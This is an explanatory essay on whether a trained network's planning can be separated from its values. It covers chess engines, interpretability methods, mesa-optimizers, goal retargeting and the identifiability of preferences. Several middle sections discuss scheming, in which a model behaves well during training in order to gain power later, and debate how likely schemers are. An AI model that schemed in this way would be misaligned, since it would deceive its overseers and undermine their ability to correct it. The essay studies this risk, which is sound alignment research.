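# Whether Planning and Values Can Be Separated Inside a Neural Network

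## What would it mean to separate search from evaluation?

A classical chess program has a search routine, which plays out sequences of moves on an internal board, and an evaluation function, which scores each resulting position. A programmer can rewrite either one without changing the other, so the program's planning and its values (in a thin sense) are separate things. Neural networks can also learn to play chess and to plan, but a training process produces them by adjusting a very large set of numbers together until the whole network performs well. It is unclear whether such a network contains a planner and a set of values that can be changed independently, or whether "planning" and "values" are two descriptions of the same computation.

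### A chess engine with two parts

The design goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed nine subprograms and a master program. Most of the subprograms deal with the rules, such as listing the legal moves of a bishop. One of them, T8, calculates the score of a position, and the master program, T9, compares the scores and picks the move. T9 calls T8 on a position and T8 returns a single number; T9 needs nothing else from it. Shannon's illustrative score is a weighted sum of differences between White and Black:

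score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃) + …

In each term, a and b are White's and Black's counts of some feature, and w is the feature's weight. A queen weighs 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns each subtract half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. The king weighs 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

In *Learning to Play* (2026), the computer scientist Aske Plaat gives an example of a game tree small enough to work through by hand. The program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions, or leaves. Each leaf has two arbitrary numbers, one labelled "value" and one labelled "material" (the chess term for the pieces a side has left).

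The search routine, minimax, works backwards from the leaves. It treats the opponent as always choosing the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lowest of its three leaf scores. The program then plays the move worth the most.

| Move | Leaves scored by "value" | Lowest | Leaves scored by "material" | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 7, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 2, 9, 4 | 2 |
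| 3 | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 3, 7, 1 | 1 |

The program plays move 2 when the score is "value" and move 1 when it is "material". The minimax routine is identical in both cases. In Plaat's code, a one-line function looks up the score of a leaf, and only the label in that function changes.

*Search*, or planning, is computation that generates and compares courses of action before the system commits to one. *Evaluation* is computation that scores states, actions or plans as better or worse. *Retargeting* means changing what a system plans towards while leaving its planning ability in place, as the change of label does here.

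AI safety researchers care about the distinction because, if planning and values are separate inside a trained system, its competence could carry over to new situations while its values do not, and the system would capably pursue the wrong goal. The separation might also offer a remedy. John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) finding the search process inside a trained model and pointing it at a target people choose, though researchers dispute whether trained networks have a replaceable goal.

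Working engines allow the swap too. When Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, gained a small neural network as a second evaluation function in 2020, its developers kept the old handcrafted one, and users could switch between them with a single option. Both were used with the same search, alpha-beta, which is a faster relative of minimax. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported a gain of more than 80 points of Elo, the standard chess rating. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. Stockfish 16.1 later removed the handcrafted function.

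However, the swap separated search from evaluation a little less cleanly than it appears. In the notes to Stockfish 12, the developers attributed the jump in strength to the network and to tuning of the whole engine. In Stockfish 18, the search adjusts evaluations as it runs, using patterns in the positions already searched.

Shannon had already seen why search and evaluation are hard to separate. His evaluation score is meaningless halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is a queen ahead for exactly one move. He therefore wanted a test of whether a position is quiet enough to score, and another function to estimate whether a move is worth exploring, with high values for checks and captures. Both belong to the search, but both depend on judgments about what matters in chess. He conceded that there is no sharp line between the features of a position that the evaluation should handle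 and those that should be left to look-ahead.

Improving an estimate is also different from changing the goal. Stockfish's two evaluations both estimate who stands better in ordinary chess, so exchanging them did not change what the engine plays for. A commenter under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* imagined changing the goal by making Stockfish maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search would still run, but the shortcuts that speed it up work by identifying moves that are likely to win, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The engine would need new shortcuts to play the pawn game well. So a part can be easy to replace even if the rest of the system is poorly suited to the replacement.

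### Networks, trunks and heads

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Each *unit* multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer's activations are the input to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. In a chess network, the input encodes the board position.

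Networks that choose actions usually output a policy, a value function, or both. A *policy* maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A *value function* estimates the future reward expected from a state (written V) or from an action in a state (written Q). Many networks compute both using a shared stack of layers, called the *trunk*, followed by a small set of separate layers for each output, called the *policy head* and the *value head*.

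AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, has a network of this kind, as did its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) attributes AlphaZero's superhuman play to the network combined with Monte Carlo tree search, a separate program that samples promising lines of play instead of trying every move. Without the tree search, AlphaZero chooses moves directly from the network's move probabilities.

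The policy head does not correspond to the chess engine's search, nor does the value head correspond to its evaluation.

A policy head turns the trunk's activations into move probabilities, but we can't tell from those probabilities whether the trunk compared possible futures. A network might favour a capture because it looked ahead, or because similar captures tended to work out in training. In AlphaZero, the policy steers the tree search towards some moves and away from others, much like Shannon's function for judging whether a move is worth exploring. Ranking moves from better to worse is itself a form of evaluation, so the policy head does some of what the engine analogy assigns to the value head.

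The value head has the opposite problem, because it may have no influence on the move. If the two heads branch off the same trunk, the policy head does not use the value head's output. Deleting the value head from a trained network would then leave the move probabilities unchanged, although it would harm the tree search, a separate program that uses the value estimates. Any evaluation that shapes the network's own choice must therefore happen in the trunk or the policy head. McGrath and colleagues found signs of such evaluation when they looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's internal layers. The concepts ranged from the presence of a passed pawn to a full assessment of the position, and the researchers could recover many of them more accurately from those layers than from the raw board input.

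### Mixed units and separate directions

Looking inside a trunk is hard because each unit usually has more than one job. In a *distributed representation*, each item of information is spread over many units, and each unit helps code many items. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers have moved from studying single units to studying *subspaces*, which are sets of directions in a layer's activations that need not line up with any unit.

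A plan signal and a value signal can occupy separate directions in a layer even when every unit carries both. Suppose a layer has two units, and training has made the first unit's activation p + v and the second's p − v, where p is the plan signal and v is the value signal. With p = 3 and v = 1, the activations are 4 and 2. A later layer can recover p as half their sum and v as half their difference. Setting the first unit to zero changes the activations to 0 and 2, so the later layer gets p = 1 and v = −1, which are both wrong. Subtracting what the original activations have in common, their average of 3, instead leaves 1 and −1, so the later layer gets p = 0 and v = 1. This removes the plan signal and leaves the value signal unchanged.

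Setting units or directions to zero in this way is called *ablation*, which means removing part of a network to see which abilities suffer. The most persuasive result is a *double dissociation*, a standard that comes from the study of brain damage. Damage to one part impairs function A but not B, while damage to another part impairs B but not A.

A *probe* is a small model, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a layer's activations without changing the network. McGrath and colleagues used this method and say explicitly that it can show only correlation. A concept that a probe can detect may have no effect on the network's later computation.

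*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Ablating the same activations might also remove the information that the sentence is in English or that it is about a location. Patching preserves that information because both sentences share it, so the test isolates the landmark. To study a chess network's evaluation in the same way, an experimenter would pick two positions that differ in who stands better and in as little else as possible.

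Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the normal ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. If two components can each do a job alone, corrupting one changes nothing, and an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the component had no role. Language models do contain backup components that become active when others fail.

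### Four places to look for a split

A split between search and evaluation could show up in a network's behaviour, its wiring, the geometry of its activations, or the effects of interventions. The chess engine shows the split in more or less all four, which makes it a misleading model for other systems.

In behaviour, a split would mean that skill and preference vary independently, so the system stays competent when its goals change. But we can infer little about a system's mechanism from its behaviour. Shannon considered a "dictionary" listing every possible chess position with the right move beside it, and dismissed it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. If someone had the storage, they could fill the dictionary by running Plaat's kind of engine on every position, and make a second one using a different scoring function. Neither dictionary would contain a search or an evaluation,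 yet the first would play exactly the engine's moves, and the second would look from the outside like the same planner with new values.

A split in the wiring would mean that units form groups with strong weights within each group and weak weights between groups. Failing to find such groups doesn't rule out a split of another kind. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network at each time step, on eleven small cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate the parts of the network used for two tasks with no computational requirements in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating sets of units scored 0.00 on their measure of double dissociation. Rotating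 the activations first and ablating subspaces instead raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. A method that only sorts units into groups would have missed this. Networks with the softplus activation function already scored 0.59 at the level of units, so a routine design choice can determine whether a split is visible at that level.

These two tasks were simple and did not involve chess, and neither is planning or valuing. Still, the result counts against inferring that functions are inseparable because the units are mixed. Saha and colleagues also reject the opposite inference. A distributed representation need not contain any subspaces that serve one computation but not another, so distributed coding alone does not settle whether two functions can be separated.

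Geometric evidence is also incomplete, because a direction that tracks how good a position is may sit in a layer without any later layer using it. Only an intervention can show whether the network uses that direction, and interventions are harder to interpret than they seem. Barez and colleagues warn that pushing activations along a chosen direction can change several features at once, or produce the intended behaviour through an unintended pathway, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. For example, an edit that seems to give a network a new goal could work by overriding how the network usually chooses actions, without changing its values.

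## Why do people disagree about whether a network has a separate goal?

Around 1990, philosophers argued about whether a neural network could contain separate beliefs and desires, and AI safety researchers now ask much the same about an AI system's goal. Part of the disagreement is about what training produces, and experiments could settle that part. The rest arises because people use "goal" to mean both a pattern in a system's behavior and a part inside the system.

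### Sixteen propositions in one network

People usually explain each other's actions by beliefs and desires, a theory philosophers call *folk psychology*. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) argued that folk psychology treats each belief or desire as a discrete state that has a meaning and can cause behaviour on its own. For example, Henry can forget only that the car keys are in the refrigerator and keep all his other beliefs. Alice may want both to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. People assume there is a fact about which one took her there today.

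Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network that seemed to have no such states. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a proposition encoded as 16 bits, with "Dogs have fur" written as 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in its training set.

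If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, this network has 73 adjustable numbers: 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to a unit's sum. All sixteen judgments depend on the same 73 numbers, and no number is reserved for the fact that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in a judgment. They trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and they could find no part that stored the extra fact. They concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist. They thought the argument extended to desires.

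The comparison between the two networks is weak evidence. Networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights usually end up with different weights throughout, so scattered differences don't reveal how either network stores a fact. Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that a hidden discrete code might exist and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to critics to show that one was likely. The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues are a partial example of such a code. In some of them, ablating units failed to separate two tasks, but ablating subspaces partly succeeded.

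An experimenter could test the claim on the small network by looking for an edit that removes "Dogs have fur" and leaves the other fifteen judgments unchanged. Retraining the network until it gave one wrong answer would not be enough, because its 73 parameters leave room to add an exception. The edit would have to remove something the network was already using for that proposition. If no choice of directions allowed such an edit, Ramsey and colleagues would be right about that network.

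### Discrete roles without discrete parts

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected one step of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues move from "no identifiable part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing". But a representation spread over many units can still have effects. Egan compared it to a gene, which can have a distinct role in heredity even if biochemistry has no use for its molecular structure as a unit. (Her example, the sickle-cell gene, was a poor choice, because biochemists can describe that mutation exactly. The general point doesn't depend on it.)

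She also cited a small network built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which an experimenter can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed. Ramsey replied that no feature of their model was both truly distributed and causally discrete. Much of this dispute depends on what counts as a part. A direction in a layer's activations can involve every unit, which makes it distributed, but an experimenter may still be able to delete it alone, which would make it discrete in the sense that matters for changing a goal.

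The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test for whether a belief caused an action that doesn't require locating the belief in any part of the system. The belief is a cause if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who dials 999 after seeing a car crash would not have done so without believing there had been a crash, but would have done so without believing that cats have fur. Stich objected in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the test fails when another belief could have led to the same result. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief exposes the butler's alibi as a lie. If he reasons from the train, the train belief is the cause, yet without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. An experimenter who ablates a goal representation and sees no change in behaviour faces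 the same problem, because a backup component may have taken over.

Ramsey and colleagues also argued that the many possible networks storing "Dogs have fur" share no feature that a theory of networks could describe. If the same were true of goals, a method for finding the goal in one network would be useless in another. Later evidence suggests otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar activation patterns when trained on the same task.

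Stich himself came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument, which goes from the claim that much of our common-sense view of beliefs is wrong to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. That step requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to, and he thought no theory gave a determinate answer in such cases. Similarly, if researchers search a network thoroughly and find no separate goal, they have learned that it lacks a certain kind of part, but it may still have a goal in some other sense.

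The argument about beliefs applies only partly to goals. Thousands of facts have to share the same weights, whereas a single overriding goal would affect nearly every decision. Training could mix the facts together but keep the goal separate, or it could store the facts separately in a network that has no goal.

### Optimizers that training produces

Much of the safety debate's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The learning algorithm is the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible weights for ones that perform well. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*.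 The chess dictionary described earlier would not be an optimizer, even though it would be optimized for winning.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *inner alignment* for the problem of what objective a mesa-optimizer will have and how to align it. A mesa-optimizer may have a harmful objective even if the base optimizer's objective is harmless.

The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires both a search and an explicit objective, so it isn't evidence of how often training produces the two. A network that mixes them beyond recognition doesn't contradict the definition, because it isn't a mesa-optimizer. An explicit objective also isn't necessarily replaceable. A network might represent its objective in a readable form and still have a search so specialised that it would fail with any other objective. Researchers have called a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban a mesa-optimizer, but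 evidence that it searches isn't enough to show that its objective can be exchanged.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay written with Hubinger's guidance, distinguishes two ways of having a goal. A system is *behaviourally* goal-directed if attributing a goal to it helps predict what it does. It is roughly *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. A system can be the first without being the second, as when a program solves mazes with a good collection of rules of thumb instead of a systematic search. The essay conjectures that behavioural goal-directedness implies the mechanistic kind under certain assumptions, such as a sufficiently diverse environment. It leaves open how much "cached optimization" rules of thumb can hold, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

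### Pointing the search somewhere else

Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on the mechanistic kind. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They would then find its internal search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. This assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the target and a search process that can be redirected. Wentworth expected that researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before the search is fully formed. If it worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, but people would still have to choose the right target. He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

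The main objection in the comments concerns the shortcuts that make a search fast. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends whichever partial route has the lowest g + h, where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance remaining. One commenter argued that changing the goal means changing h, and that good estimates are very specific to their goals. Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates automatically. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination as h, and the same formula works for any destination.

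The two views predict different results from editing a network's representation of its destination. If Wentworth is right, the network computes its estimate of progress from that representation, so the edit would change the estimate too. If the commenter is right, the destination is built into the weights that produce the estimate, so the network would go on measuring progress towards the old destination.

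The same commenter doubted that a system's choice of plan depends mostly on how it compares plans. A learned system might consider ten plans and pick the best, so its choice would depend heavily on which ten it generated. With a new scoring rule, it would pick the best of ten plans generated for the old goal. An experimenter could test this by changing the scoring rule and checking whether the network considers different plans or only ranks the same ones differently.

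Wentworth pictures an AI that repeatedly calls a general search on subproblems. He would retarget only the "outermost call" and leave the other calls free to solve whatever it requires. His evidence is that people can similarly take on new tasks without being rebuilt for each one. A colleague of his, for example, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books internationally by Christmas and set moderation policies for a website. But this shows only that people accept new assignments. Someone who agrees to find the housing usually keeps the same reasons for having a job. A network could likewise have a slot for its current task but no comparable slot for whatever makes it take on tasks at all. Wentworth also concedes that most people act from habit most of the time.

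A clean search could still have an imprecise target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, an essay on the proposal, raises the possibility that a network's concepts for the things people care about might be very fuzzy. A search using those concepts would then only roughly target what people had in mind.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes the picture behind much of this debate as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". The engine includes the system's knowledge of the world, its reasoning about means and ends, and its other skills. Goal-directedness is *clean* if the system divides this way. It is *messy* if it comes from a tangle of impulses and rules of thumb that different situations trigger, with no firm line between final goals, intermediate goals, skills and beliefs. Carlsmith treats the difference as a spectrum and says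 he is not fully clear on it.

Carlsmith places humans somewhere between explicit planners and collections of habits. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, which suggests a reusable planning engine, but they also reach into a cookie jar without having decided to. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same instincts would misfire in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure for speed in a narrow range of environments to favour habits. AI systems with limited resources face both pressures, so he thinks even somewhat superhuman ones may stay somewhat messy, mixing explicit reasoning with habits.

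The distinction matters most for his main subject, *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. If goals are clean, a small change to the slot could turn an honest model into a schemer that immediately uses all its skills for the new goal. If they are messy, training would have to change many habits and patterns of attention before the new goal brought any benefit.

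Carlsmith doubts that, in messy systems, a schemer would perform as well in training as a model that cares about the task itself, though people often assume it would. He compares two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's horror distracts him and makes him gentler with the animals. Bob's compassion is tied to both his values and his abilities, so changing one would change the other. But people do sometimes work well for purely instrumental reasons, as Carlsmith notes of spies in governments they despise, so values like Bob's don't always hurt performance.

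Scheming may also require a cleaner separation between goals and planning than good behaviour does. A helpful assistant can rely largely on well-trained habits, but a schemer has to behave well because it calculates that doing so helps it gain or keep power, and it has to be able to drop the habits when that calculation changes.

If a network's goal is separate from its planning ability, one small edit should change what the network pursues across many unrelated situations without reducing its skill in any of them. The same sort of edit would change choices in only some situations if the two are mixed together, and it would damage abilities along with preferences.

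### Does a goal slot pay for itself?

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that networks have no separate slot to be filled with a random goal. They were answering an argument for expecting schemers, which are models that behave well in training for ulterior reasons. According to that argument, many different goals would make a model a schemer and few would lead it to behave well for the intended reasons, so a model with a more or less random goal is likely to be a schemer. Belrose and Pope countered that training a whole network for a particular task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules, so a network with a reusable engine and a replaceable goal would perform worse. They also held that goals are patterns in a system's behaviour, not things inside the system that produce that behaviour.

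Wentworth replied that training a system as a whole can still produce modules, as evolution did when it selected whole organisms and produced very modular ones. He also argued that compression favours a general search procedure. Training tends to find solutions that take relatively little information to specify, which helps explain why large networks generalise to new data. One search procedure that accepts many goals may take less information to specify than a separate solution for each problem.

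A maze shows when this argument works. In a 10-by-10 grid with one fixed exit, a table giving the right move from each of the other 99 squares needs 198 bits, at two bits per move. A map needs 180 bits, one for each possible interior wall, but using it requires a search procedure, which almost certainly needs more than the 18 bits saved. If any of the 100 squares can be the exit, storing a table for each exit takes 19,800 bits, while the map still takes 180. The map and search procedure together are then far more compact than the tables, provided that the search can take the exit as an input.

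So compression favours a replaceable goal when the goal varies during training, but gives little reason to expect one when the goal stays fixed. Training a system to follow many instructions varies its assigned task, so compression favours making the task replaceable, but the system's deeper reasons for following instructions may never vary. The compression argument also leaves out computation time. Looking up a move takes one step, while a search takes many, and a network has a limited number of layers in which to run them.

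Wentworth thought nobody understood search or the biases of training well enough to formalize his argument, and he doubted, with low confidence, that a general internal search would be compact in the architectures of the time. Another participant pointed out that if training favours simplicity, it should favour the simplest goal consistent with the training problems, so there is no reason to treat all possible goals as equally likely, as the counting argument does. Compression could therefore produce Wentworth's goal slot without supporting the counting argument, which Belrose and Pope set out to refute.

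To support the compression argument, researchers would need to find one planning mechanism that a network reuses across many tasks, with the goal as an input. Finding largely separate machinery for each task would support Belrose and Pope's claim that goal slots are inefficient. Their other claim, that goals are patterns in behaviour, is harder to test by examining a network's internals. The two chess dictionaries have different behavioural goals even if neither contains a slot. In defence of this claim, one of its two proponents pointed out that common training methods directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. That is true, but training does so by changing weights, and different internal mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

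### Values as many influences

Pope is also a leading researcher in *shard theory*, a more specific version of the messy picture. It describes values as a collection of influences on decisions, or "shards", that different situations activate. On the podcast AXRP, he said that human values affect both which plans come to mind and how people rank them. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building will first imagine firefighters rescuing her. An explosion that throws her body clear would also get her out, but hardly anyone would think of it.

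If Pope is right, the part of a mind that proposes plans already contains values, and replacing the part that ranks them would leave half of the old values in place. This claim is stronger than the objection about shortcuts, because it implies that even a slow and thorough planner would lean towards some outcomes. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that people also think first of things that are familiar or easy, which has little to do with values in the sense that matters for AI. Pope answered that the difference depends partly on what other people approve of and partly on what a person would endorse on reflection. That may be a fair account of how people use the word "values", but it makes the distinction depend partly on things outside the planning mechanism, so an experimenter who examined only that mechanism might not find it.

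Shard theory allows for some separable parts. A network could have ten influences that an experimenter can remove one at a time, without having a single goal. An edit would support this if it removed the network's attraction to one thing, in the situations that normally trigger it, without changing its other preferences or its skill. A single representation that redirects the network in every situation would count against the theory.

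Pope therefore doubts that any process can aim an AI at an arbitrary goal. He would instead try to reproduce, as far as possible, the process by which people form their values. He compares this to copying a painting by repainting it instead of photographing it, since a painter may reproduce features that nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork.

### What survives without a clean split

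Retargeting depends most on the goal being separate. It requires a search that the system uses for everything important, a target that can be replaced, and shortcuts and proposed plans that follow the new target. The argument based on counting possible goals depends on separation nearly as much, because it compares systems with different goals and assumes that all of them would be equally capable. In a network that mixes values and skills, some combinations of goals and capabilities may not exist, or may be too hard to reach through training.

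The concern that a capable system could act against people's interests doesn't depend on a clean split between planning and values. Carlsmith points out that humans are messy and seek power anyway. But a messy system is harder to predict. If a system has one explicit goal, knowing that goal helps us predict much of what it will do in unfamiliar situations, but with many influences we would also need to know which ones each situation activates. By the end of the dispute over goal slots, both sides accepted that a system could pursue large-scale goals aggressively without any internal search. They still disagreed about how dangerous internal search is. One of Belrose and Pope suspected that it is almost always harmless, while Wentworth doubted this, at least for search general enough to solve new kinds of problems.

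## Is there only one way to divide a network into planner and values?

A network could divide into a planner and a set of values in many ways that all fit the evidence equally well, a possibility left out of the dispute over goal slots. When the only evidence is behaviour, there are always many such divisions. Researchers can rule out some of them by examining the network's internals, but only if they limit how they translate its activations into the parts of an algorithm.

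### An agent that always goes left

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether an observer could work out what people want from what they do. In its setup, a *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each state. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its skill. A pair (p, R) fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

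Suppose an agent turns left at every junction. At least three pairs fit this policy.

| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Left |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Left |
| Goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Left |

The first agent likes going left and does what it likes. The second dislikes going left and reliably does what it dislikes. The third has a habit that no reward would change, so its row could contain any numbers.

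Armstrong and Mindermann gave recipes for constructing a planner and a reward function that together produce any given policy. The first assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else. The second reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward. The third uses a planner that ignores its input. This third recipe is enough to prove their first theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

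Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as whether every reward should be doubled, and others can be removed by observing a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. Neither is true of the ambiguity that arises when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

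A wrong guess can lead an assistant to harm the agent it is meant to help. If it clears the path on the left, it helps the first agent but harms the second. Armstrong and Mindermann used a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no policy is safe for an assistant that knows nothing about the rewards. Whatever policy it follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

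### Why the simplest pair doesn't settle it

Two of the three pairs look contrived, but choosing the simplest pair that fits does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Each recipe turns a policy into a pair with only a few extra lines of code, so the contrived pairs are at most slightly more complex than the policy. They are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

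A chess engine shows what goes wrong. The shortest description of its policy is probably the engine itself, with its search and its scoring function. Someone could label that whole program "planner" and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. The new description is only a few lines longer, and according to it the engine has no values. The two descriptions contain the same program and differ only in where they draw the line between planner and reward. (The compression argument for goal slots is unaffected, because it concerns which program training produces and not how to label the program's parts.)

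The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair of planner and values is by far the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limited the result to languages that can express their recipes briefly.

They also conjectured that, for people, the sensible pair is more complex than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A sensible account of a person has to describe their biases in detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular account includes information about whoever wrote it. This part of the argument is qualitative, and it may not apply to an artificial agent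 built from a short program, whose sensible pair could be as simple as any other.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length makes no difference to the habit planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but it still allows using one contrived pair in some states and another in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what other people want.

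### Reading a policy as an evaluation

One common assumption is that an agent usually chooses well and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. *Entropy-regularized* reinforcement learning gives this idea an exact form. The agent maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of its action probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, multiplied by a constant λ called the *temperature*. The best policy then satisfies

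Q(s, a) − V(s) = λ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

Suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the temperature is 1. Then Q − V is ln 0.8, or about −0.22, for left and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, for right. Subtracting the second from the first cancels V, so Q is higher for left by ln 4, or about 1.39. At a temperature of 2, the same behaviour implies a gap of about 2.77. So we can't tell from the policy alone whether the agent has weak preferences and follows them closely or has strong preferences and follows them loosely.

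The policy also leaves V open. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers an observer who knows the policy, the temperature, the discount rate and how actions change the state. Even this observer can choose any value function and find a reward function to match it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit. If we take the free function in it to be V, the formula is

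r(s, a) = V(s) + λ log π(a | s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, E is an average over the possible next states, and γ is the discount applied to future reward. Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so moving the last term to the left-hand side gives the identity above.

Suppose that left leads to state A and right to state B, that γ is 0.9, and that V is zero in the current state and in B. If V is also zero in A, the immediate reward is higher for left (−0.22) than for right (−1.61). If V is 10 in A, the immediate reward for left has to be −0.22 − 9 = −9.22, which is lower than the reward for right. The agent goes left 80% of the time in both cases, but it does so for the immediate reward in the first case and for what comes later in the second.

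*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts one free choice of this kind for every state. It then considers observing a second expert with the same rewards but a different discount rate or environment. This could narrow the choice, but only if the observer can assume that both experts act optimally, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann did not make.

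So we can translate any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability into a ranking of the actions, with a size for each gap between them. This only changes the units, and it works however the system produces its probabilities, even if it looks them up in a stored list. The ranking also depends on assuming that the agent more often takes the actions it likes better. For an agent like the second one in the table, the same probabilities would give the opposite ranking.

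The translation recovers only how much better one action is than another, not how good the situation is overall. A chess network might give two moves probabilities of 80% and 20% in both a winning position and a losing one. A value head estimates who is winning, so it can contain information that the move probabilities lack.

### What the inside adds

The three left-going agents behave identically, but they are different when written as programs. The first stores 1 for left and 0 for right and takes the action with the higher number. If a programmer changes the number for right to 5, the agent turns right. The second program takes the action with the lower number, so the same change has no effect, but changing the number to −5 would make it turn right. The third program has no stored numbers. The theorem about behaviour therefore doesn't apply when someone can inspect and edit the agent.

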